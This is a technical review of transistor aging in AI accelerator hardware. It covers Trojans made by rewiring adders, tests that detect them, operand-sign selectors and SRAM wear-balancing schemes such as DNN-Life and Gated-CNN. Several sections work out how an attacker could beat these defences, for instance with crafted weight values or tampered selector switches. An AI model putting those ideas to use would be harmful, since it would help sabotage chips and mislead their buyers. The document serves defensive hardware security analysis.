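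Heidary and Joardar note that visual inspection is less likely to catch an attacker who alters fewer adders. This is true of a person looking at photographs, but software that compares every pin would detect even a single swap if the images were good enough to trace each wire.

The method works against a foundry because the designer still has the original. But a dishonest supplier delivers the altered block as the original, so the finished chip matches it. If the supplier delivers source code that only describes a multiplication, the buyer's design software chooses the adders and their connections, and the swaps probably don't survive. But if the supplier delivers a finished layout, the buyer has nothing to compare it with. An unusual order of inputs doesn't prove malice, because design software often swaps equivalent inputs to speed up a path.

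*Reliability Based Hardware Trojan Design Using Physics-Based Electromigration Models* (Cook, Sadiqbatcha and colleagues, 2019) discusses another defence, split fabrication, in which an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted factory adds the metal layers. The designer can inspect the transistors in between, and the foundry never sees the complete design. Researchers have made working chips this way, but the paper reported that industry had not adopted it. The paper concerns electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal atoms of a wire until it fails. To prevent rewired adders, the trusted factory would have to make the layers that connect one adder to the next. These tend to be the lowest and finest layers, so the factory would need equipment nearly as advanced as the foundry's.

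### Timing analysis with aged gates

A buyer with a finished layout can calculate how it will age. Ordinary timing analysis takes the delay of each type of gate from a library and adds up the delays along every path. An aged library gives the delays of worn gates instead. To make one, Sarmadi and colleagues calculate the threshold shift for each duty cycle from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%, and simulate every type of gate with its transistors shifted by those amounts. To detect Trojans, they also run the circuit on many inputs, work out each gate's duty cycle and take its delay from the matching library entry.

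Before anyone makes the chip, the buyer could check for rewired adders by having its own software produce a multiplier of the same type and comparing the two designs' predicted speeds at the end of their planned lives. If the supplied multiplier slowed by a further 29%, the buyer would have a reason to reject it, whether or not the supplier meant any harm.

To detect the rewiring, the library would need a separate duty cycle for each gate input. In their experiments on a neural network, Sarmadi and colleagues gave every gate the same level of aging, which would make the original and rewired multipliers look almost identical. Their libraries for detecting Trojans are more detailed, but they describe each gate by one duty cycle for its PMOS transistors and one for its NMOS transistors. If the PMOS figure is an average over the gate's inputs, swapping two inputs doesn't change it.

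The analysis also can't find a change that the foundry makes after receiving the design, because the buyer's files don't contain it.

### Aging a few samples on purpose

Burn-in means running new chips hot and at a raised voltage so that weak ones fail before sale. Cook and colleagues simulated a week of burn-in at 117 °C and 5% extra voltage, and found that it would reveal electromigration Trojans set to fail early but not slower ones. To escape it, attackers would have to set the failure so late that the chip might go out of use first. Shiyanovskii and colleagues considered accelerated aging tests impractical in production because each takes days. But if an attacker changed the masks, testing a small sample of chips would be enough.

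A tester can look for rewired multipliers before they fail. Raising the clock speed until errors appear reveals a chip's longest delay, and the tester can then age the chip and measure again. By the sixth-root law, a chip gains 41% of its four-year slowdown in the first week of normal use, so an eventual difference of 29% would already be about 12%. Based on Heidary and Joardar's own figures, which rise more slowly at first, the difference after a week would be about 3%. Extra heat and voltage would increase both estimates. Even 3% might be measurable, because comparing a chip with its earlier self removes most of the effect of manufacturing differences between chips, which can be several times larger.

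The chip should run real neural networks rather than a standard burn-in program, which might switch every wire evenly and so hide the imbalance that the attack exploits. The second measurement has to follow quickly, before the transistors recover.

It is harder to know how much a clean chip would have slowed. Comparing one multiplier with its neighbours doesn't help if they all have the same swaps. Karimi, Danger and Guilley suggest estimating a chip's age with a built-in ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose frequency falls as the chip ages. The same circuit could serve as a reference here, and a chip whose multipliers slowed much more than its oscillator would be worth inspecting more closely. They did not test this use, and the designer would first have to calculate how much the slowing of the two should differ in a clean chip.

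Sreedhar, Kundu and Koren (2012) warn in *On Reliability Trojan Injection and Detection* that a Trojan can include countermeasures against such tests. Rewired adders have no spare circuitry for countermeasures, so the main risk is a badly chosen test.

### Short-term aging tests

The burn-in test takes days because wear has to build up first. Short-term aging reveals a small amount of wear sooner, because a given shift in threshold voltage slows a circuit more at a lower supply voltage. Modern regulators can change the supply voltage in less than a microsecond, too fast for the transistors to recover, so timing errors appear for a while.

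Surabhi and colleagues developed this effect into a test for Trojans. It works as follows:

1. Simulate a clean chip at several voltages, clock speeds and levels of aging, and compare its outputs with the correct answers.
2. For each input, count the bits that wrongly changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Then calculate both figures again with more weight on the leading bits.
3. Train a classifier on these error patterns. It sees only the clean chip and learns to report anything that looks different.
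4. Stress the real chip at a high voltage, lower the voltage and apply test inputs, preferably with the clock running faster than its rated speed.
5. Give the resulting errors to the classifier, and take a majority vote over many inputs.

The tester doesn't have to activate the Trojan or own a chip that is known to be clean, because the simulation provides the reference.

Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied the method to simulated 14-nanometre circuits in *Trojan Detection in Embedded Systems With FinFET Technology* (2022). Sarmadi and colleagues, in an article mainly about retraining networks to tolerate aging, report that the accuracy exceeded 95% for all 15 Trojans tested, 14 in encryption circuits and one in a small microcontroller. The four in RSA circuits needed only five inputs each. For the ten in AES circuits, five inputs gave an accuracy of 65% to 69%, not much better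 than the 50% expected from guessing, and reaching 96% to 100% required a vote over 640 inputs.

The fast clock matters at 14 nanometres because the normal supply is only 0.8 volts, which leaves less room to lower the voltage, but it is not enough by itself. In the 2020 study of 45-nanometre circuits, a classifier trained on overclocked but unaged chips missed 74% of cases in which the RSA circuit contained a Trojan.

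All of these results come from simulation, although the researchers added random manufacturing differences. NYU Tandon's *Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Controlled Short-Term Aging* announced a $359,000 grant to make 28-nanometre chips with and without Trojans, but the results that Sarmadi and colleagues summarised in 2026 were still simulated.

### Would the test find a swap?

Every Trojan in the 14-nanometre tests came from a public collection of altered encryption circuits and microcontrollers, and none worked by rewiring adders. Most Trojans add gates, which put an electrical load on the wires they connect to. This load can slow signals on those wires from the first day, even if the Trojan never activates. Rewired adders add no such load, so the 95% figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

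The classifier may still have some success, because it works from the pattern of late bits, whatever causes it. The inputs of a full adder usually have slightly different delays, so a swap could change that pattern even in a new chip. The attack also concentrates on the slowest paths, where errors appear first. In the 2020 study, the RSA Trojan lay on the critical path and was much easier to detect than the AES Trojans, which were thousands of paths away from it.

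The extra aging may be too small to see in a short test. After an hour of stress, the 29% difference would be only about 5% under the sixth-root law, or 0.3% if Heidary and Joardar's figures are extrapolated. Lowering the supply from 0.8 to 0.6 volts would more than double these, to about 12% and less than 1%. Surabhi and colleagues allowed for 5% variation between chips, plus random variation within each chip. A 12% difference might stand out against that, but one of less than 1% probably would not.

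In an accelerator, the tester would also have to measure each multiplier separately, because a systolic array normally outputs sums of many products. Matrices that are zero except for one entry would isolate one product at a time. Averaging over the thousands of identical multipliers would then reduce the random variation.

Like the comparison of wiring, the test needs a trustworthy design to simulate. If a supplier had already swapped the inputs, the classifier would learn to treat the altered circuit's errors as normal. The buyer would then have to rely on aged timing analysis, or on measures that work during use, such as periodic tests or changing the signs of operands to even out the stress.

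No one seems to have published an experiment on whether the short-term test works on rewired adders. Running one would take little effort, because simulated versions of the altered multipliers already exist and the classifier takes about five minutes to train on a laptop.

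## Balancing stress in multipliers by changing operand signs

Heidary and Joardar showed that rewired adders can wear out a multiplier without changing its results. Their *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (2026) proposes a defence that similarly moves stress between transistors, using the fact that A × B equals (−A) × (−B). A small selector circuit gives the multiplier both numbers as they are or both negated, whichever puts less stress on the transistors closest to failing. The selector works while the chip is multiplying, so it doesn't need idle time.

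### One product, two bit patterns

Chips usually store negative whole numbers in two's complement, in which negating a number means inverting every bit and adding 1. Heidary and Joardar use the example of 100 × 1 in an 8-bit multiplier.

| Operand | Original form | Signs changed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 = 01100100 | −100 = 10011100 |
| B | 1 = 00000001 | −1 = 11111111 |

Both forms give 100, but the first has 12 zeros among its 16 bits and the second has four. Zeros stress PMOS transistors, so changing the signs relieves some transistors but stresses others that were not stressed before. If the newly stressed transistors are the more worn ones, the change does harm, so negating every pair would not lengthen the multiplier's life.

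Negating a number leaves its lowest 1 and any zeros to the right of it unchanged, so 100 and −100 have the same last three bits. Negating zero changes no bits.

Negating −128, the lowest number that 8 bits can hold in two's complement, leaves it unchanged. The highest number is 127, so 128 doesn't fit, and inverting 10000000 and adding 1 gives 10000000 again. A circuit that tried to change both signs in −128 × 5 would multiply −128 by −5 and get 640 instead of −640. Of the 65,536 possible operand pairs, 508 would give a product with the wrong sign. Heidary and Joardar don't mention the problem, but it is easy to fix. The chip could use 127 as the negative of −128, which makes the product less than 1% too small, or the software could keep −128 out of the data.

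The multiplier also has to treat its inputs as signed numbers. Some accelerators store the values passed between layers as unsigned numbers from 0 to 255 and would need a ninth bit to hold the negated values.

### Choosing the form

Heidary and Joardar begin with an ideal selector, a table with a yes-or-no entry for every operand pair. They simulate aging to find the transistors that will fail first, then mark whichever of each pair's two forms puts less stress on those transistors. Since this moves stress to other transistors, they simulate aging again with the updated table. If a different transistor now fails first, they add it to the list and repeat until no new ones appear.

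A table of 65,536 entries is too large to put in every processing element, so the practical selector is a handful of gates that read only the few input bits that best predict the table's answer. The best pair among the 16 bits is the top bit of A, which gives its sign, and the lowest bit of B, which shows whether B is odd. Four bits are enough for an array multiplier and six for a Wallace tree. Measured against the table, these selectors have F1 scores (which penalise both missed and mistaken changes) of 99.1% and 98.4% respectively.

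In simulations with identical transistors, the ideal selector lengthened the life of an 8-bit array multiplier by 73%, and the four-bit selector lengthened it by 72%. For the Wallace tree, the gains were 59% and 57%. The 75% in the paper's abstract comes from an ideal selector in a 12-bit array multiplier.

Manufactured transistors have slightly different thresholds, so the first one to fail differs from one multiplier to the next. Heidary and Joardar simulated this variation for a 128-by-128 systolic array and counted the whole array as failed when one transistor in any of its 16,384 multipliers reached the limit. With this variation, a single selector lengthened life by only 44%, and in some cases not at all. They therefore put several selectors in each processing element, with each selector designed for a different set of weak transistors, and use the one that suits that element's multiplier.

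Someone has to identify that transistor. Heidary and Joardar assume that a factory test or a built-in self-test will reveal the transistors' condition. Such tests normally show whether a signal arrives on time. They don't measure the threshold voltage of one transistor among the hundreds in a multiplier, and the paper gives no method for determining it.

### What it costs

These are the results for an 8-bit array multiplier with manufacturing variation. The costs are relative to one processing element.

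| Selectors | Added lifetime | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.57% | 1.9% | 0.17% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 48.99% | 2.8% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 57.15% | 4.4% | 0.36% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 57.25% | 6.2% | 0.49% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 57.29% | 6.9% | 0.62% | 2.9% |

There is no reason to fit more than three. Heidary and Joardar say the chip can hide the delay by running the selector for the next pair while it multiplies the current one. Without that overlap, the selector would be a poor choice, because with a 10% guardband, adding the same 2.7% to the clock period would, by the sixth-root law, lengthen the time to the first timing error 4.2-fold.

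Even with the delay hidden, a designer could get the same gain by slightly widening the guardband. A 57% longer life corresponds to only about 7% less threshold shift, so it would be enough to widen the guardband from 10% to 10.8%, which lowers the clock speed by only 0.7%.

The area figures also look too low. To avoid a negation circuit in every processing element, the chip calculates the negatives once, at the edge of each row and column, and sends both forms through the array. Each element must then receive, store and pass on 32 operand bits instead of 16. Heidary and Joardar attribute the extra area to the selectors' few gates and don't mention the added wiring or storage.

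By a rough count, an 8-bit processing element with a 24-bit running sum has about 3,600 transistors, assuming 28 for a full adder, 24 for a flip-flop and 6 for an AND gate. Sixteen more flip-flops and sixteen switches to choose between the two forms would add about 480, or 13%, not counting wiring. If the 4.4% covers only the selectors, the total overhead with three selectors would be about 17%. The power figure may also be too low, since moving the extra bits uses energy.

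Floating-point numbers need more hardware because their mantissas have no negative form. Heidary and Joardar estimate the area of the additional negation circuit at roughly 1/n for an n-bit mantissa, or 4% for a 32-bit number with a 23-bit mantissa. But many AI accelerators use shorter formats such as bfloat16, which multiplies 8-bit values, so the same formula gives about 12%. Heidary and Joardar propose the floating-point version but have not simulated it.

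### Comparison with other schemes

Heidary and Joardar compared their selectors with a controller that adjusts supply voltage and frequency. The controller lengthened life by 53%, which was more than a single selector did but slightly less than three selectors did.

They also tested two schemes that invert every bit of a number (one's complement). One does so at random, and the other aims to make each bit 0 half of the time. Judging by the differences reported, the random scheme added about 38% to lifetime at its best setting and the other about 23%. The comparison is odd because both schemes were meant for memory. The second comes from *Analysis and Mitigation of NBTI Aging in Register File*, a study by Kothawade, Chakraborty and Roy of the small memory that holds a processor's working values. Memory can invert a number again when reading it, but a multiplier given inverted numbers would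 return the wrong product. For example, inverting 100 and 1 gives −101 and −2, whose product is 202 instead of 100. To get the product of the original numbers A and B, the circuit would have to subtract A + B + 1, and Heidary and Joardar don't say whether their comparison allows for this.

The random scheme's result is still interesting. Without knowing which transistors are weak, it achieved most of what a single selector did.

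### From one worn transistor to a timing error

In these results, "lifetime" ends when the current through any one transistor has fallen to half its original value. Heidary and Joardar note that the usual limit is a loss of 10% to 25%. At the voltages they used here and in their rewiring study, halving the current takes a threshold shift of about 175 millivolts, far more than the 50 millivolts that Sarmadi and colleagues expect after ten years. A path whose gates had all shifted by 32 millivolts would already be 10% slower, so a chip with an ordinary guardband would make errors long before any transistor lost half its current.

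The choice of limit has little effect on the percentages. If added wear follows a power law, a transistor that takes 57% longer to lose half its current also takes about 57% longer to lose a tenth of it.

A more serious weakness is the focus on a single transistor, because a timing error depends on the total delay of a path. Suppose half the gates on a path have a duty cycle of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and a selector brings them all to 0.5. By the duty-cycle law, the most stressed gates would last nine times as long, but the path would last only 1.5 times as long because its other gates would age faster. Heidary and Joardar acknowledge that the first transistors to fail may not be on the critical path. In that case, reducing their stress would not delay the first timing error, and moving that stress onto the critical path would make the error happen sooner.

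The simulations also used random operands, whereas neural networks produce many zeros. If either operand is zero, every one-bit product inside the multiplier is the same in both forms, so the selector can do almost nothing to balance stress in the adders. The gain with a real network is therefore likely to be smaller. Changing signs may also cause some wear. Going from 1 to −1 flips seven of the eight bits, which could add to hot carrier injection, an effect the simulations left out.

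The assumed temperature of 25 °C is low for a busy chip. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (Grinshpun, Ramadan and Gabbay, 2026) simulated 16-nanometre circuits at 90 °C to 125 °C. If the whole array were equally hot, every multiplier would age faster and the percentage gain would stay about the same. But temperatures on real chips differ by 10 to 15 °C between regions. Under the sixth-root law, the MAGIC results imply that life is 2.7 times as long at 80 °C as at 100 °C. At that rate, a multiplier 10 °C hotter than its neighbours would wear out about 1.65 times as fast, and three selectors could not make up for that difference.

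Grinshpun and colleagues studied signals passing between two blocks, one of them 15 °C hotter than the other, with no guardband. When the sending block was hotter, its signals arrived up to 41.5 picoseconds late, about 4% of the clock period. When the receiving block was hotter, its clock signal was delayed, so new data could arrive up to 4 picoseconds too early and overwrite the old data before the flip-flop had captured it. A slower clock doesn't fix this early-arrival error, and neither does a selector that only reduces stress in the multiplier.

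### Would it resist an attack?

Heidary and Joardar designed the selector for natural aging and did not test it against any attack, including their own. The following analysis is inferred from the design.

A customer who knows how the selector works could choose numbers whose bits change little when negated. In two's complement, 64 is 01000000 and −64 is 11000000, so the six lowest bits are 0 in both. A neural network whose weights were all 0, 64 or −64 would hold six of the eight weight bits at 0 whatever the selector did. Of the 64 one-bit products in the multiplier, 48 would stay constant, most of them at 0, which is the most harmful case. Such a network would look like an ordinary model stored at low precision. Whether it would slow the critical path depends on the circuit.

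The attacker could also target transistors that the selector doesn't protect. The list of weak transistors is complete only for the random data used to compile it. With other data, the rule may regularly pick the form that wears out a transistor missing from the list.

Choosing between the two forms at random would stop an attacker from controlling the selector, and the results of the random inversion scheme suggest that it would keep much of the benefit. Random choice would not help with zeros or with weights such as 64.

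How well this defence protects a chip with rewired adders depends largely on who rewired them. If a supplier delivered an altered block, the buyer would run the selection procedure on that block. The simulation would show the overstressed transistors failing first, and the selector would protect them even if nobody had noticed the tampering. If a foundry made the change later, the selectors would still be based on the original wiring and might relieve the wrong transistors. A factory test could not correct the choice, because the chip would not yet have begun to wear.

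The protection would be modest in either case. An attack that raised the worst transistor's threshold shift by 8% would cancel the gain from three selectors, and the simulated rewiring made an array multiplier's critical path 29% slower.

The selector is also a new part that a dishonest foundry could alter. If the foundry swapped the two inputs of each switch, the chip would always use the more harmful form. It would still multiply correctly, so it would pass the same factory tests as a chip with rewired adders.

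### Other ways to balance arithmetic circuits

In *Combating aging with the colt duty cycle equalizer*, Gunadi, Sinkar and colleagues (2010) spread wear by having a processor alternate between normal and inverted data and swap its left and right operands from time to time. Heidary and Joardar now suggest the same swap for adders. The 2010 technique, Colt, recovered 27% of the speed lost to aging and lengthened the mean time to failure by an estimated 40%, with overhead its designers called trivial. Colt doesn't need a map of weak transistors because it alternates between modes instead of protecting particular transistors.

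*Asymmetric Aging Effect on Modern Microprocessors* (Gabbay and Mendelson, 2020) addresses aging in idle units. In its simulations, programs without floating-point arithmetic left the floating-point units under constant stress throughout. The paper counters this with a small generator that slowly feeds pseudorandom bits into an idle unit. In a floating-point adder, the generator brought most signals close to a 50% duty cycle, though a few stayed constant.

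The generator takes up 872 square micrometres in a 28-nanometre process, uses 107 microwatts and adds 80 picoseconds of delay. Gabbay and Mendelson consider the area and power negligible, but the delay is 8% of a clock cycle at one gigahertz and could matter on a critical path. In an accelerator, the generator could protect processing elements that are idle because a matrix is smaller than the array, but it would not protect them from an attack that keeps them busy.

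Uneven wear in systolic arrays can cause temporary faults that make a model much less accurate. In *The Effect of Asymmetric Transistor Aging on Systolic Arrays*, Ramadan, Shomron and Gabbay (2025) found that faults in fewer than 1% of events cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 by 32% to 50%. A vision transformer lost almost 90% at a fault rate of about 0.8%, so transformers are not generally safe from such errors. Their countermeasures had "minimal power and area overhead", according to the abstract.

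Nearly all of this work relies on simulation. Hebrew University's *Mitigating Asymmetric Transistor Aging for Enhanced Chip Durability* describes an exception, a project that put a RISC-V processor on an FPGA, aged the chip artificially and reported that redistributing stress worked. The test did not involve a systolic array.

A more thorough change is to use a different number system. Moghaddasi and Nam (2024), in *Redundant Number-based NBTI Stress Reduction for Lifetime Resilience Enhancement*, represented numbers with the digits −1, 0 and 1, which gives most values several forms. For example, 11 can be 8 + 2 + 1 or 8 + 4 − 1. They simulated processing elements that take in one digit at a time and ran real neural networks on them. The average duty cycle fell from 0.71 to 0.52, and the threshold voltage shift after ten years fell from 29.3 to 27.9 millivolts. This small reduction extended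 lifetime from 11.5 to 15.6 years, with failure defined as a 10% rise in threshold voltage.

The new element is 34% larger and uses 26% more dynamic power, a large overhead for a gain of four years. But it is also much faster, because carries no longer travel the full length of a number. Its shortest clock period is 1.37 nanoseconds, compared with 2.81 for the conventional element. Running it at the conventional element's speed would give a guardband of 105%, which exceeds the 72% slowdown in the most extreme rewired-adder simulation.

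## Balancing stress in on-chip memory

An accelerator keeps the weights and activations it is working on in memory next to its processing elements. Training fixes the weights, and activations are the values that one layer of the network passes to the next. The memory is usually static RAM (SRAM), whose cells age even when the chip is idle, because holding a bit keeps a transistor under stress.

### A cell that never rests

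A standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four form two inverters, each with one PMOS and one NMOS transistor, connected in a loop so that each inverter's output is the other's input. One output is always 0 and the other 1, which keeps the bit in place. The remaining two, called pass transistors, connect the cell to the wires for reading and writing.

One of the two PMOS transistors in a memory cell always has a 0 on its gate and is under NBTI stress, while the other recovers. If a cell holds 0 for 90% of its life, one transistor has a duty cycle of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The more worn transistor limits the cell, so the best duty cycle is 0.5 for both, which requires the cell to hold 0 and 1 for equal times.

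Uneven wear makes a cell less stable. During a read, the connecting wires pull the output that is at 0 slightly upwards. A healthy cell keeps its value, but unequal PMOS thresholds can cause the read to flip the bit, as *Older and Wiser* (2024) describes. The worn transistor supports the value the cell usually holds, so a cell that has nearly always held 0 becomes worse at keeping a 0. Engineers express stability as the static noise margin, the largest disturbance the cell can withstand without flipping.

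Hanif and Shafique (2021) calculated in *DNN-Life* that a cell loses 10.82% of this margin in seven years if it is perfectly balanced and 26.12% if its value never changes. If the loss follows the sixth-root law, the constant cell loses as much in 13 days as the balanced one does in seven years. A fourth-root law, which is closer to the MAGIC results, gives about 75 days.

Experiments on commercial SRAM chips support the mechanism, though they did not measure noise margins. In *Unlocking Hidden Secrets*, Tisha, Odom and colleagues (2026) found that holding a value for a long time ages one of a cell's two PMOS transistors and has a lasting effect on the state in which the cell powers up. Alternating between all 1s and all 0s evened out the wear by aging the fresher transistor.

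### Skewed bits and repeated weights

Some bit positions have the same value in almost every weight. Suppose a network's weights range from −0.6 to 1.0, and software converts them to whole numbers from 0 to 255 to save space, a step called quantization. Most weights are close to zero, which becomes 96. Every weight between about −0.2 and 0.2 becomes a number from 64 to 127, which begins with 01 in 8-bit binary, so the memory cells that store the top two bits rarely change.

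This method is asymmetric quantization, which sets the scale to run from the smallest weight to the largest. Symmetric quantization maps zero to zero, so in two's complement, small positive weights begin with several 0s and small negative weights with several 1s. These leading 0s and 1s roughly balance if the network has equal numbers of both kinds of weight.

Hanif and Shafique measured the share of 1s at each bit position in two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. The share was close to half at every position only in AlexNet with symmetric 8-bit quantization. VGG-16 was less balanced in the same format, and asymmetric quantization skewed both networks. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, the low bits were evenly split between 0s and 1s, but the high bits were not.

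An even split does not guarantee balanced cells, because the network uses the same weights for every input. If the weight buffer holds a twentieth of the network, the chip refills it 20 times per inference (one run of the network). Each cell then cycles through the same 20 bits, and some cells happen to get mostly 0s or mostly 1s. For K refills, with a probability ρ that any bit is 1, the expected share of cells that hold 1 at most b times or at least K − b times is

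share = Σ C(K, i) × ρⁱ × (1 − ρ)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed over i ≤ b and i ≥ K − b

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i refills out of K. With K = 20 and ρ = 0.5, 11.5% of cells hold one value at least 70% of the time. With K = 160, fewer than one in a million do.

### Random inversion of weights

DNN-Life adds an encoder in front of the weight buffer and a decoder behind it. When the chip writes data, XOR gates in the encoder invert every bit if a random bit is 1 and leave the data unchanged if it is 0. The chip stores the random bit so that the decoder can restore the original weights. A weight of 01100000 might enter memory as 10011111 on one inference and unchanged on the next. The processing elements receive the same weights in the same order as before, so the schedule of computation doesn't change.

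Each cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 after a write, whatever the weight. Its duty cycle therefore approaches 50% as writes accumulate, and after 10,000 writes of equal duration it typically deviates by half a percentage point. The random bits come from a small ring oscillator, which may produce one value more often than the other, so the controller periodically inverts the oscillator's output. In simulation, this correction restored the balance even when the oscillator produced 1s 70% of the time.

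A simpler scheme inverts every other write to the same location. It fails when the number of refills per inference is even, because each weight is then stored in the same form at every inference. If a cell's successive bits are 0, 1, 0, 1, the inversion turns them into 0, 0, 0, 0 and makes the wear worse. With an odd number of refills, each weight would alternate between its original and inverted forms and balance perfectly. A designer could get the same effect with an even number by swapping which writes are inverted after each inference, but Hanif and Shafique did not test this.

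Another method rotates the bits within each word, so that each cell holds bits from different positions over time. Rotation can't help much if the word has too many 0s.

Hanif and Shafique first simulated AlexNet on an accelerator with a 512-kilobyte weight buffer. With DNN-Life, every cell lost about 10.8% of its margin in all three number formats. With 32-bit floating-point weights, plain inversion limited most cells to the same loss but left 4% of all cells, or about 168,000, at the highest level of wear.

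They then simulated a chip similar to Google's TPU, with a 256-kilobyte weight buffer and symmetric 8-bit weights. Plain inversion worked as well as DNN-Life for AlexNet and VGG-16 but left almost every cell badly worn when the chip ran a small network that recognises handwritten digits. That network has about 228,000 weights, few enough to fit in the buffer at once, so each cell probably stored too few different bits. DNN-Life balanced the cells for all three networks, while rotation did not fully balance them for any.

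The table compares 64-bit encoders in a 65-nanometre process.

| Encoder | Delay (picoseconds) | Power (microwatts) | Cell area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 977.7 | 345.2 | 9,035 |
| Plain inversion | 811.6 | 10.7 | 195 |
| DNN-Life | 581.8 | 13.7 | 295 |

DNN-Life's encoder uses 28% more power and 51% more area than plain inversion, but far less of both than rotation. Its delay is shorter than inversion's, which is surprising for a circuit that does more, and the paper does not explain why. The table also leaves out the decoder. If the chip draws one random bit per 64-bit word, storing those bits for a 512-kilobyte buffer takes another 8 kilobytes, or 1.6% more memory.

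### Weights that stay in place

DNN-Life works only if the chip keeps rewriting its weights. *Retention-Aware Computing* (Tambe, 2026) classifies weights as long-lived on-chip data and activations as short-lived. If a whole network fits in the buffer and the chip loads it once, the encoder draws each random bit once, and every cell holds the same value while the network stays loaded.

The remedy is to invert the stored data from time to time. *BTI in SRAM* (Hamburger, 2020) describes a software routine that does this without extra circuit area. An accelerator would also have to record whether the weights were inverted.

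Weights also stay in place in accelerators that multiply inside the memory array, the kind that *Older and Wiser* examines. A decoder can't restore an inverted weight there before the multiplication. But if a column of cells stores 1 − w instead of each bit w, its output is the sum of the inputs minus the correct result, so subtracting that output from the sum of the inputs would recover the correct result. Babu and colleagues found very few studies of aging in such memories. One of these studies proposes switching frequently between active and inactive transistors.

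Memory can still fail if the circuits around its balanced cells wear out. Babu and colleagues identify the sense amplifiers, which detect the small voltage difference that a cell produces during a read, as the most vulnerable part. DNN-Life may help here too, because the sense amplifiers read the randomly inverted bits before its decoder restores them.

### Switching off activation memory

In *Gated-CNN*, Landeros Muñoz, Valero and colleagues (2022) protected activations instead. They had first put permanent faults into random bits of three image networks and found that accuracy was more sensitive to faulty activations than to faulty weights, even with only 0.001% of bits faulty. In two of the networks, faulty weights did not reduce accuracy at any fault rate tested.

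Their simulated accelerator has two activation buffers of 2 megabytes each, divided into eight banks. One buffer supplies the current layer's inputs while the other collects its outputs, and they swap roles for the next layer. The researchers ran eight networks and recorded how each cell aged:

- Activations were mostly close to zero. In VGG-16 and SqueezeNet, the median cell held 0 more than 90% of the time in every bit position. Three networks never stored a negative activation, so their sign bits stayed at 0.
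- The bits that represent fractions flipped most often. A flip causes HCI in the inverters' NMOS transistors.
- Every layer started at address 0, so the low addresses did most of the work. Reads outnumbered writes 201 to 1, and because each access switches the pass transistors, these suffered far more HCI than the inverters did.

Gated-CNN spreads this wear by storing successive layers in successive banks. If one layer occupies banks 0 to 2, the next layer in the same buffer starts at bank 3. Once the chip has finished with a layer, it disconnects that layer's banks from ground. Both outputs of every cell in those banks then drift to 1, so both PMOS transistors recover at once, which never happens in a cell that holds data. The cells can't flip or be read while they are off. The controller switches banks on again ten cycles before the chip needs them.

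Gated-CNN sets how many bits of each 16-bit word hold the whole number and how many hold the fraction, without inverting any bits. It assigns the spare bits to the fraction. In the whole-number part, they would always be 0.

These are the simulated reductions in threshold shift after three years.

| Transistors | Average reduction | Reduction for the worst transistor, by network |
|---|---|---|
| PMOS (NBTI) | 49% | 20% to 51% |
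| Inverter NMOS (HCI) | 68% | 28% to 67% |
| Pass NMOS (HCI) | 85% | 29% to 64% |

The last column matters most because one bad cell can corrupt data. In the study's aging model, NBTI grows with the fourth root of time, so the smallest PMOS reduction, 20% for AlexNet, would make the worst PMOS transistor last 2.4 times as long. HCI grows with the square root of time, so the smallest NMOS reductions would roughly double the life of the worst NMOS transistor.

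The control logic adds 0.09% to a buffer's area and 0.78% to its leakage power, and the transistors that disconnect the banks add another 1.39% to the area. Switching off idle banks saves much more power than the logic uses.

Landeros Muñoz and colleagues criticise DNN-Life for worsening HCI with its extra flips, but did not measure by how much. A cell that would always have held 0 now flips on about half of its writes. However, reads cause no flips, and random inversion adds no reads, so the damage to the pass transistors stays the same. The objection is stronger for activations, which the chip writes more often than weights that stay in place.

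### Language models

Neither study included a large language model, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how one ages on-chip memory. In 2026, Sarmadi and colleagues analysed a complete network in hardware, but they covered only its logic gates. The best evidence comes from research on model compression, which describes how skewed the models' bits are.

Many language models use the bfloat16 format (BF16), which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. According to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the weights, while the sign and mantissa are nearly random. *ZipServ* (2026) found that seven exponents covered more than 95% of the weights in several models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model that *LCT* (2026) examined, 9 to 11 exponents covered at least 99% of the weights.

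These exponents share their leading bits. The exponent is 01111001 for 0.02 and 01110111 for 0.005, and it begins with 0111 for every weight with a magnitude from about 0.00003 up to 2. Four of the 16 cells that store such a weight therefore hardly ever change. An error in the top exponent bit would also do the most damage. Flipping it from 0 to 1 would multiply the weight by 2¹²⁸, turning 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶.

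Activations vary more. LCT reports 0.63 to 3.91 bits of information in the eight-bit exponent, and the lowest figure is for a layer whose outputs are mostly zero. All 16 bits of a zero are normally 0, so the cells holding that layer's mantissas would be unbalanced too. *LEXI* (2026) found a similar skew in the key-value cache, where a language model stores results for the words it has already processed.

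Plain inversion might be enough for the weights of a large model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes in BF16, so a 100-megabyte buffer would need 160 refills to process one word. With that many refills, the sign and mantissa cells would nearly balance by themselves, and inverting every other write would balance the constant exponent bits. AlexNet is a reason for caution, because plain inversion left 4% of the cells badly worn even though the network's 32-bit weights refilled the 512-kilobyte buffer more than 400 times per inference.

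Gated-CNN is harder to adapt because it depends on idle memory banks, and an accelerator that serves many users at once would probably fill its spare memory with their key-value caches.

### Choosing data to wear out the memory

Neither DNN-Life nor Gated-CNN was tested against an attacker, so what follows is inferred from their designs.

On a chip without balancing, customers who can load their own model could fill the model with one repeated weight and hold every memory cell constant. Plain inversion would stop this attack but not a slightly better one. In 8-bit two's complement, inverting every bit of 5 gives −6. If the model alternated between blocks of 5s and blocks of −6s, and the chip inverted every second block, the memory would always contain the pattern for 5. The attack would work even though the model's outputs would be useless.

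Random inversion prevents this because the attacker can't predict whether the chip will store data in its original or inverted form. But the attacker can still control how often the chip writes. In DNN-Life as published, if a small model stayed in the buffer for months, the chip would choose at random only once whether to invert its data, and each cell would then hold the same value until the next write.

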